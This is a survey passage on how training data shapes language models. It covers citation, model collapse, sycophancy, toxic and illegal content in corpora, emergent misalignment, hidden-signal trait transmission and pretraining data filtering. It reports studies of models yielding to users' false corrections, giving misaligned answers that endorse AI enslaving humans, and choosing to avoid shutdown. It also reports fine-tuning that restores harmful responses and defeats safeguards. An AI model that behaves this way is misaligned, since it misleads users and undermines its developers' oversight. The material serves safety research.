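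Citing a particular document is harder for a model than using a label in the prompt. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) attached an identifier to each document in a corpus of invented biographies, then trained the model to give the identifier with its answers. The model learned to do this fairly well, even for documents the citation exercises had not covered. But the biographies used a few fixed sentence patterns, which made each fact easy to connect to its identifier.

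With real documents, adding a title to the end of each text barely helped. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, further trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers and newly written documents. They also generated exercises in which the model had to supply the facts when given a title, or the titles when given facts from several documents. The table shows percentages for questions about scientific papers. A citation counted as correct only if it named the paper the question came from.

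| Method | Answer accuracy | Correct citations |
|---|---|---|
| No further training on the documents | 65.9 | 0.6 |
| Title added to each document | 65.7 | 2.4 |
| Titles and exercises in both directions | 66.6 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4.1, with three examples in the prompt | 93.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-4.1 knew most of the answers but could not name any source paper. The exercises made the Qwen model much better at citation but hardly changed how many questions it answered correctly, so knowing a fact and knowing its source seem largely separate. Although the exercises contained seven times as much text as the original documents, about two-thirds of the citations were still wrong by this strict standard. The software restricted the Qwen model to citing titles in the corpus, so it could name the wrong paper but could not make one up.

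Naming a whole dataset is much easier. *DebugLM* (2026) describes models that tag their answers with the source dataset, and one of them chose the right tag about 96% of the time across five datasets. A small separate classifier did slightly better, at 98%, using only the finished answer. Such a tag could help a developer find the dataset responsible for a bad answer, but it would not give a reader a page to check.

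### Training on machine-written text

Without labels, a model also cannot distinguish machine-written pages from human-written ones. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, ran an AI-text detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl. It estimated in October 2025 that about half of newly published articles were mainly machine-written, and that the share had been roughly level since May 2024. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, examined 900,000 pages that were new in April 2025. It found some machine-written text in 74% of them, but only 2.5% seemed to be entirely machine-written.

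These figures disagree partly because many authors now use a model to edit or expand their own text. Detectors also make mistakes. Both estimates cover only new pages, so the share in a whole corpus should be lower.

The best-known concern about machine-written text is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose rare content. For example, one page in a corpus of a million might describe a rare disease. If a model learns exactly how common each subject is and writes a new corpus of the same size, that corpus will contain one page about the disease on average. But the chance that it will contain none is (1 − 1/1,000,000)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 37%, and if each later model trains only on the previous model's output, none can recover a subject once it has disappeared.

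If *q* is the chance that a subject starting with one page is lost within a given number of rounds, the chance with one more round is e<sup>*q* − 1</sup>. For a subject that starts with *k* pages, the chance of loss within the original number of rounds is *q*<sup>*k*</sup>, because the descendants of every page have to die out.

| Pages at the start | Lost after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
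|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% |
| 20 | practically 0% | 0.2% | 3% |

This model's only errors come from chance. Real models also fit their data imperfectly, and developers often make them favour their most probable outputs, which removes rare content faster.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated model collapse in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each later model on the output of the one before it. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from about 20 to 28 on the original task. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each round, the model deteriorated only slightly.

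Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued the same year that developers have no reason to throw away their human-written text. The researchers added each round's output to the existing data instead of replacing it. In a simple statistical model, the error grew without limit when new data replaced the old, but stayed below a fixed level when the data accumulated. Small language models and models of images and molecules behaved similarly. In the example above, the original page about the disease would still be in every later corpus.

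A weaker form of the problem may remain. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), mainly with mathematical models, that even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can make a model's performance level off, rather than get steadily worse, as its corpus grows.

Machine-written text can also be better training material than the average web page if developers choose it carefully. Machine-written text made up about 40% of the training mixture for Microsoft's phi-4 in 2024. The model outscored GPT-4o, which had generated much of that text, on tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics. Developers can check a mathematical answer or run code and discard the failures, so the text they keep is more accurate than the generating model's output as a whole. Facts are harder to check this way. Microsoft reported that phi-4 still hallucinated facts and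 attributed this to the model's small size.

Model collapse is therefore unlikely if developers keep their human-written data and filter the machine-written data. A more immediate risk is that unfiltered machine-written pages repeat one model's errors, such as the invented references now in scientific papers, until the repetition looks like independent confirmation.

### Where sycophancy comes from

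An answer can also be one-sided because the model agrees with the user, a tendency called sycophancy. Researchers have often blamed this on post-training, which can reward agreement. Two studies from October 2026 tested that explanation on open models with published checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 checkpoints from five families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B". They measured each model's lead, meaning how strongly it preferred its own answer to the claimed one, and how much the claim reduced that lead. A claim that reduces the lead by 1 leaves the answer unchanged if the lead was 3, but switches it to the claimed answer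 if the lead was 0.5.

Every base model already moved towards the claimed answer. In 196 of 200 comparisons between claims, such as a professor's and that of a stranger who is usually wrong, base models and the finished models trained from them gave more weight to the same claim. Part of the effect has little to do with deference, since mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's claim. Post-training increased the lead of a model's preferred answer over the alternatives, so finished models changed their answers less often even when a claim influenced them as much as before.

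The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The three base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their correct answers. The finished models gave up more than half of the answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. In the Tülu 3 family, this happened most after training on example answers and less after the later training on preferences, so rewards for agreement cannot be the only cause.

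Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lines and found that yielding to objections usually began before post-training. They showed each model a short moral story and a verdict they had written for it, then measured how much more often it dropped the verdict when the user disagreed than when the user made a neutral remark. In OLMo 3 7B, this gap rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, when the developer introduced data containing instructions late in pre-training. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until post-training. Between the base and finished models, the gap typically changed by only about 11 points, up or down.

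The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Yao and colleagues tested answers that the models had chosen, whereas Huang and Cai supplied the verdicts, which a base model may have been unlikely to keep. Some developers also now include examples of instructions and replies in pre-training data, so a base model may already have learned how an assistant behaves. In that case, pre-training data contributes to sycophancy through text that resembles post-training data rather than errors in ordinary web pages.

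Post-training more clearly affects which questions a model yields on under pressure from users. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions for Tülu 3 8B from other checkpoints, after accounting for how the models answered without pressure. Predicting from the model's own preference-stage checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, compared with 19% for a different model trained from the same base. Two assistants can therefore yield to users on different questions even if they share all their pre-training data.

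A model that accepts a user's false correction has not necessarily lost the correct fact. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) call this acceptance "collapse" in *Knowledge After Collapse*. They tested models that had answered a factual question correctly in two wordings, pressing them to accept a false answer. In 46 cases where Llama 3.2 3B accepted it, they asked the question again. The model answered correctly 16 times when it could still see the whole conversation, and 42 times when they replaced the conversation with the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The same comparison showed no statistically clear difference for the Qwen and DeepSeek models they tested.

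## How harmful material in the data becomes harmful output

Training data collected from the web includes hate speech, pornography and instructions for crimes. A model may repeat this material or copy its tone, and it may learn facts that someone can misuse. It may also learn a persona, such as a villain's, that affects its answers on unrelated subjects. Post-training makes these effects less visible, but researchers disagree about how much it removes from the model.

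### What web corpora contain

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, examined a million pages each from Common Crawl and two filtered collections derived from it, C4 and FineWeb. They had GPT-4o label pages as toxic if they promoted harm and as topical if they only discussed it. For example, a page that romanticises suicide is toxic, while a page about preventing it is topical. The table gives the percentage of pages in each group.

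| Type of page | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Toxic: misinformation, bias and extremism | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Toxic: self-harm, including extreme dieting | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| All toxic pages | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| All topical pages | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.6 |

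C4 and FineWeb leave out pages with certain sexual or hateful keywords, which helps explain why they contain less toxic sexual material than Common Crawl. But a page that encourages extreme dieting may contain none of those words, and FineWeb has a larger share of toxic self-harm pages than Common Crawl. FineWeb had about 15 trillion tokens when it was released, so its toxic pages contain nearly 600 billion tokens if they are of average length.

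These shares are estimates for English pages only. On 491 pages labelled by two experts, GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it called toxic were toxic. It had particular trouble with news reports that quoted hateful statements without endorsing them. Toxic pages are much rarer on the web than in that test, so false alarms may make up a larger part of the shares in the table than they did in the test.

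### Abuse images in image datasets

The best-known case of illegal training material concerns LAION-5B, a public list of 5.8 billion links to captioned images. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the list included links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse images, and used classifiers to find further candidates for outside experts to check.

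The report identified 1,008 links, about one in every 5.8 million, according to LAION (2024), the nonprofit that published the dataset. LAION withdrew the dataset immediately. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from Thiel and child-protection organisations. Many of those links were probably dead. LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit, but this applies only to images the organisations already knew about. LAION's original filters had missed these links, and it now recommends checking against such lists in addition to filtering.

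Withdrawing a dataset does not change the models already trained on it or delete other people's copies. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, reported a similar discovery in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors. The Centre found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected showed the abuse or exploitation of minors. More than 250 academic works had cited or used the dataset, or used a classifier trained on it.

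Amazon's much larger number is harder to interpret. In 2025 it sent NCMEC, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, more than 1.1 million reports of possible abuse material in AI training data. Amazon removed the material before training, according to a Bloomberg story in The Star, *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026). It had set its scanner to flag even doubtful matches, so a high percentage were false alarms. Amazon said that none of the reports involved AI-generated material, though Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that many people took them as evidence of a surge in AI-generated images.

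Amazon also said it did not have the details of the material's origin that investigators would need. Without those details, it was harder to find victims and have the images taken offline. NCMEC received more than 12,000 other reports of abuse material in AI training data that year.

### Repeating harmful text and its tone

A base model is likely to continue a hateful opening in the same tone. Samuel Gehman and colleagues tested this in 2020 with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 openings taken from web text. The models they tested sometimes produced toxic text even when the opening was harmless. They scored the output with an automatic tool that mainly detected hateful and sexual language, so the test missed harms such as medical misinformation.

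Mendu and colleagues built a broader test, HAVOC, from 10,376 web passages. They cut each passage off at the point where a toxic continuation seemed most likely, then had six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families continue it. On average, 26.7% of the continuations were toxic. The rate was 76% for toxic openings, 12% for topical ones and 10% for safe ones.

The 76% figure probably overstates how much toxicity the models added. GPT-4o judged the opening and continuation together, so a toxic opening could make the whole passage count as toxic even if the continuation was mild. The other two rates avoid this problem, though some labels are doubtful. One published example labelled toxic is a remark that doctors can have an "I know everything" attitude.

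HAVOC also does not show which training pages caused the toxic continuations, because Mendu and colleagues did not train comparison models on cleaner data. In the source-label experiments described above, putting Wikipedia's address before the text made toxic output less likely, which is some evidence that models associate tone with source. Few users encounter either effect directly, because most use post-trained models.

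### Dangerous knowledge and harmless data

A corpus without toxic pages could still teach a model dangerous facts. Mendu and colleagues class tutorials on ethical hacking as topical, and a developer would normally want to keep them. But an explanation of how a software flaw works can help people exploit it as well as repair it. Whether the model's answer is harmful depends on the user's request and whether the model complies.

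Models can also combine things they learned separately. In 2021, for example, OpenAI showed its image generator DALL-E drawing armchairs in the shape of avocados. Similarly, a language model that has learned how banks write to customers and how to write persuasively can produce a fraudulent email, even if its training data contains none.

The same ability complicates the LAION-5B case. Thiel notes that image models can turn a photograph of a clothed person into an explicit image. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Generative ML and CSAM* describes offenders using models and techniques developed for adult content to produce abuse material. Removing every illegal image from a corpus is necessary, above all to protect the victims, but may not prevent a model from producing new ones. Thiel measured what the dataset contained, not how much the illegal images contributed to the models' output.

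### How a narrow lesson can change a model's behaviour

Some training data affects a model's behaviour on subjects that don't appear in the data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the researchers expected.

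The fine-tuned model also began giving harmful answers to ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions. On a set of eight questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

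Three comparisons help to explain the change:

- Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect.
- Neither did the same insecure code when users asked for it, for example for teaching purposes.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not show the same broad change. The models trained on insecure code typically still refused such requests.

The second comparison is the most informative because the code was identical. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learned from the intent the answers implied. Giving someone flawed code without a warning implies that the assistant harms its users, whereas supplying the same code on request does not.

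This evidence comes from fine-tuning, where nearly every example can teach the same bad habit. Betley and colleagues describe a later experiment in which the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. The choice of examples also matters. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports misalignment rates of up to 60% from one selection of 5% of the harmful examples, and 20% from another selection of the same size.

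One explanation is that the model already learned harmful characters in pre-training and that fine-tuning makes it act like one of them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of internal activity that became stronger in misaligned versions of four open-weight models. When they strengthened one such pattern in a well-behaved version of Gemma 3 27B, 62% of its answers were misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

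The researchers then searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated these patterns. Many of the pages described villains, domination or manipulation. This does not prove that the models learned the patterns from such pages, especially since the models' training data is secret and the researchers had to search a public dataset instead.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes the explanation based on characters. It reports that harmful answers can largely be predicted from how close a question is to the fine-tuning data in the base model's internal representation, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Betley and colleagues similarly found that misalignment was more common when they asked for answers in the form of computer code. Vetter and colleagues' experiment shows that strengthening a pattern can cause misaligned answers,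 but not that fine-tuning always works this way.

The fine-tuning data may even look harmless and pass a check for harmful words. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 generate sequences of numbers and removed any containing numbers with negative associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. The effect requires the two models to start from the same or a closely matched base model, so it mainly concerns developers who train models on the output of related ones.

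### Can ordinary pre-training data do the same?

No experiment described here has tested whether a narrow set of harmful examples in an ordinary pre-training corpus causes emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found the effect in a base model, so it does not require earlier post-training, but they produced it by fine-tuning the model on insecure code. They also had to put their questions in a programming context, because the model answered everything with code.

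*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned data in pre-training, using an artificial set of tasks instead of natural language. The models then went through narrow fine-tuning on misaligned examples. The pre-training share had little effect on how far misalignment spread from easy tasks, but for a harder task, the measure of spread rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as that share increased. Repeating the experiment in natural language would mean training many large models from scratch, which is too expensive according to the paper.

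Vetter and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on the web pages their search had found. Human-written pages, converted into questions and answers, produced misalignment in at most 4.6% of answers, and in that case about a third of the answers were incoherent. When a language model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, the rate rose to about 10%, with few incoherent answers. Randomly chosen pages had a smaller effect when treated the same way. The subject of the pages therefore mattered, but either the format or the machine-written style mattered too, which suggests that fine-tuning a finished model on text about villains is not enough to make it behave like one.

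Pre-training data can influence a model's behaviour more directly when it describes how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on corpora that differed only in their material about AI. They tested the models on 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. On questions drawn from articles, the ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI, which made up about 1% of the training data, raised this rate to 51%, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

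The evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence for benefit. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 51% may reflect no preference rather than a tendency to misbehave. The harmful documents also made no difference on questions from textbooks, for which the researchers had written no matching documents. Models chose the misaligned action on 40% of those questions with or without the harmful documents, while the model trained on good examples chose it on 6%. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in a real situation. The good examples also did not protect models from emergent misalignment in later fine-tuning.

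### Whether post-training removes or hides harmful behaviour

Post-training can teach a model to refuse harmful requests without erasing the facts or language it learned earlier, some of which it needs to recognise harm. In a 2024 study, Lee and colleagues found that preference training bypassed a model's toxic patterns instead of erasing them, and that the toxicity could return if researchers altered the model's internal activity.

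Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, identified parameters that helped a model produce harmful responses but mattered little for ordinary tasks. Setting these parameters to zero greatly reduced harmful responses, even when the researchers used known ways of getting around refusals. They removed only 0.0005–0.001% of the parameters, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

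Altering parameters chosen using one kind of harm, such as malware, also affected other kinds, such as hate speech. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their dangers. Further training on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful responses, although some had the right form but no usable content. Most of the underlying knowledge must therefore have survived. The alteration also made the models refuse some harmless requests, including questions about personal finance.

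These results support the view that post-training hides harmful behaviour, but also show that it does more than add refusals. The parameters for harmful responses were easier to separate from the rest in post-trained models than in base models. In OLMo 3 7B, a fully open model, researchers could reduce harmful responses further than refusals alone did, but only from the preference-training stage onwards. Post-training had apparently reorganised how the model produces harmful text without removing its ability to do so.

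Other evidence suggests that post-training can remove some of what a corpus teaches. In the propaganda experiment described above, it removed most of the largest model's planted preference, though the experiment measured probabilities rather than visible answers. In Tice and colleagues' study, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI was less misaligned after post-training than the ordinary model. However, the benefit of good examples survived post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the post-trained models chose the misaligned action 9% of the time if they had trained on those examples and 34% if they had not.

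Preferences and tendencies thus seem easier to change than knowledge, but a change in behaviour can be less complete than it appears. Dubiński and colleagues found that later training on harmless data could hide emergent misalignment from general tests, according to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026). The models still gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the original fine-tuning data. Tests of a repaired model should therefore include prompts similar in subject and format to the data that caused the problem.

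## Filtering and rewriting data before training

Post-training can leave dangerous knowledge in a model that someone may later recover. Developers can instead try to stop the model from learning it by removing or rewriting documents in the corpus before pre-training. Removal seems to work better for specialised facts than for tendencies such as complying with harmful requests, and it also removes some useful text.

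### How a filtering pipeline works

A corpus can contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many to check with a large language model at reasonable cost. Developers therefore often run a lightweight test on every document and a better one on those it flags. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail such a pipeline, meant to remove specialised biology that could help someone develop a biological weapon while keeping ordinary biology.

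1. **Word list.** A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the hazardous topics, and the researchers kept 6,178 terms that were rare in other biology papers. A program then searched every document for them. About 92% of documents passed this test and stayed in the corpus.
2. **Classifier.** A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the flagged documents and gave each a probability of being hazardous.
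3. **Threshold.** The researchers chose the probability above which a document had to go.
4. **Removal.** They deleted the documents above the threshold and trained on more of the remaining text, so that every model saw the same number of tokens.

The whole process added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

A filter's threshold determines how much harmless text a developer loses to catch more of the harmful text. In a hypothetical corpus of a million documents, 10,000 are harmful. A word list flags 9,800 of them, along with 90,200 harmless documents.

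| Rule for flagged documents | Harmful removed | Harmful missed | Harmless removed | Share of corpus removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove if probability is above 0.9 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 300 | 0.5% |
| Remove if above 0.5 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1.1% |
| Remove if above 0.01 | 9,500 | 500 | 40,000 | 5.0% |
| Remove all, without a classifier | 9,800 | 200 | 90,200 | 10.0% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 removes another 1,500 harmful documents, but also 37,000 harmless ones, or about 25 for each harmful one. Removing everything on the word list catches only 300 more harmful documents and loses about 167 harmless ones for each.

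Whether an imperfect filter is worthwhile depends on the harm. Models learn a fact poorly when few documents contain it, so a filter for specialised knowledge can probably miss some documents and still be useful, but a filter for illegal images must catch every one.

O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little, so they set their threshold at 0.0105. In a test, their word list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. That share would be higher in a real corpus, where hazardous documents are rarer than in the test set, which was over a third hazardous.

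*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses a finer filter that removes single tokens and keeps the rest of the document. According to *DETER* (2026), which reviews this work, token-level filtering loses less of the useful knowledge than removing whole documents does, for the same reduction in hazardous knowledge. It also tolerates labelling errors if the developer trains the model for long enough.

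### Keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model

To measure the effect of their filter, O'Brien and colleagues pre-trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. The final stage, the last 50 billion tokens, contained more scientific text, and they could filter it differently from the main corpus. The word list alone removed 8.4% of documents from the main corpus and 9.4% from the final stage. Adding the classifier reduced the share removed from the final stage to 5.0%.

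They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about background knowledge relevant to biological threats. Many of the questions could be answered without that knowledge, and always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46%, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they hid the options and compared the probabilities that the model gave to each answer. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

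| Filter | Hazardous knowledge, options shown, % | Hazardous knowledge, options hidden, % | Average of four general tests, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.0 |
| Word list throughout | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Word list, with classifier in the final stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

The filtered models did little or no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden. They kept between 50% and 58% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when the options were shown, though some of that remaining advantage may be skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge.

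Filtering hardly reduced the models' general ability. It probably did not cause the apparent improvement in two of the filtered models, because that comes mainly from one test whose scores varied a good deal, predicting the last word of a passage. In *Deep Ignorance*, a summary for general readers by EleutherAI, the nonprofit that led the work, the researchers conclude that too little filtering is a more common problem than too much. In the paper, they also warn that removing this much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

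Anyone can download and fine-tune an open-weight model, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning usually undo safeguards added in post-training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers on the hazardous topics. The models' scores rose but stayed below those of the unfiltered model.

For comparison, the researchers added circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This post-training method scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up. Fine-tuning quickly removed the protection, even when the text was ordinary Wikipedia articles. This did not bring out hazardous knowledge in the filtered models, since they had never learned it.

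This resistance is modest in absolute terms, since the fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find it harder to get good training text than computing power, because the dataset and tests they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to make.

### When the information is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant one. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

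This weakness can be useful to a company that runs its own model. The company could offer the filtered model to everyone and connect it to a restricted library only for approved scientists. With an open-weight model, the person running it decides what information it is given.

The researchers also tried replacing hazardous knowledge with falsehoods by adding machine-written papers full of errors to the final stage of training. This did not help, and it often raised scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the model more familiar with the vocabulary, which helped it guess, and that errors invented separately for each paper did not give it a consistent false belief. In the experiments on planted misinformation described above, by contrast, many documents repeated the same false claim.

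Kyle O'Brien has since become more critical of this work. In autumn 2026 he wrote that the paper had presented filtering too favourably, since filtering does prevent learning but is not enough to make open-weight models safe. The paper had played down the problem of information supplied to a filtered model, on the grounds that someone who can search for a document could read it without a model's help. O'Brien now thinks this reasoning relied too much on the chatbots of 2025, because an AI agent that can carry out long technical tasks may help a person much more than the document alone would. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but fail as models improve, and he worries that companies treat it as a complete solution.

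### What a 33% reduction means

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced a model's accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop of only 2.9 percentage points, which Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report as "33% relative" in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*.

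The larger figure leaves out what a model could score by guessing. The questions had four options, so a model that knew nothing would get 25%. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above that and the filtered one 5.8 points above it:

(8.7 − 5.8) ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

Subtracting chance is reasonable because a filter can't be expected to push accuracy much below 25%. But it also makes the result sensitive to small errors. Each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points, and within those margins the reduction could be anywhere from about 25% to 41%.

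The unfiltered model had also learned few of the answers, so filtering could not have lowered its score by much. If a model has learned some of the answers and guesses the rest at random, an accuracy of 33.7% means it has learned about 12% of them, and 30.8% means about 8%. The same calculation for the multiple-choice scores in *Deep Ignorance* gives a fall from 24% to 12–14%.

Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, ordinary science, prose or code at the threshold they chose. Results in mathematics were noisier, with losses at some thresholds and gains at others.

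A filter that does well on test documents written by a language model may still fail on real web pages. Chen and colleagues compared six classification methods on such documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they scanned it with a much smaller fine-tuned model that had come a close second. When they added Sonnet as a second check on what the small model flagged, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge than one trained with no filtering. They suggest that this filter failed because real web pages differ too much from the test documents.

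Both experiments used models much smaller than current commercial ones. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the token-level study found that filtering reduced the targeted knowledge more in larger models, though the largest model in that study had only 1.8 billion parameters. A much more capable model might still work out some of the missing information from general science, which these tests would not show.

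### Rewriting harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, wanted a model that would refuse harmful requests and keep refusing after later fine-tuning. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. Two classifiers scored each web page for harm from 0 to 5, and the researchers used the higher score. They then built up the training data in steps:

- **Filtering.** They kept only the pages that scored 0.
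- **Rewriting.** A language model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 to add context. In one example, a page showing an old postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains this history to a child.
- **Refusals.** Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and says why.
- **Moral education.** A model turned those dialogues into educational articles.
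- **Harm tags.** The researchers scattered a special marker through harmful passages. When the finished model wrote an answer, the software repeatedly discarded the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the marker.

The table shows the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complied with. Each row from the third onwards adds to the one before it.

| Training data | Attack success rate, % | Change, points |
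|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8 | – |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8 | +5.0 |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6 | −10.2 |
| With refusals | 25.1 | −8.5 |
| With moral education | 20.0 | −5.1 |
| With harm tags | 8.4 | −11.6 |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. They say moral education brought the largest gain, but by their own figures it brought the smallest of the four. The steps might also have contributed different amounts if they had been applied in another order.

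All these models had gone through safety post-training and then fine-tuning on school mathematics. Before the mathematics fine-tuning, every model's attack success rate was close to zero. The differences in the table therefore reflect how well the effects of safety training lasted through that fine-tuning, and a developer who tested the models only beforehand would have missed them.

The last step also changes how the model generates text, so it would not protect an open-weight model from a user who switched off the special software. The tags had to be in the pre-training data. When the researchers added them only in post-training, the rate was about 30%.

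O'Brien and colleagues retested two of these models, one trained on unfiltered data and one on filtered. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with a prompt full of examples of harmful answers. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in few documents. Rudeness or willingness to help with a crime requires no such knowledge, so a model can learn it from a few examples. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why filtering worked in *Deep Ignorance* and failed in *Safety Pretraining*. It also fits the study described earlier, in which adding stories about well-behaved AI improved a model's choices.

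### Why a model may need some bad data

Removing toxic text from training data can make a model's toxicity harder to control later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on C4, a filtered web corpus, and added posts from the forum 4chan, up to 25% of the data. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and then tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

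One was steering, which identifies the pattern of internal activity associated with toxicity and shifts the model away from that pattern during text generation. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one set of prompts. The loss is the model's average error in predicting ordinary web text, so a higher loss means a less capable model.

| Method | C4 only: toxicity | C4 only: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
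|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic before treatment and less toxic after every treatment. Li and colleagues attribute this to how the model represents toxicity internally. A model that has seen few toxic examples may represent toxicity with patterns it also uses for unrelated ideas, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those ideas too. With more examples, the representation of toxicity becomes more distinct.

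Weak steering is the most useful result because it barely harmed the model's performance. The score of 2.6 under strong steering is less attractive because loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means the model typically gives the correct next token just over half the probability it did before.

The 4chan model also resisted an automated attack somewhat better under strong steering, giving harmful answers to 38.5% of 200 prompts compared with 46%. A difference this small could be due to chance.

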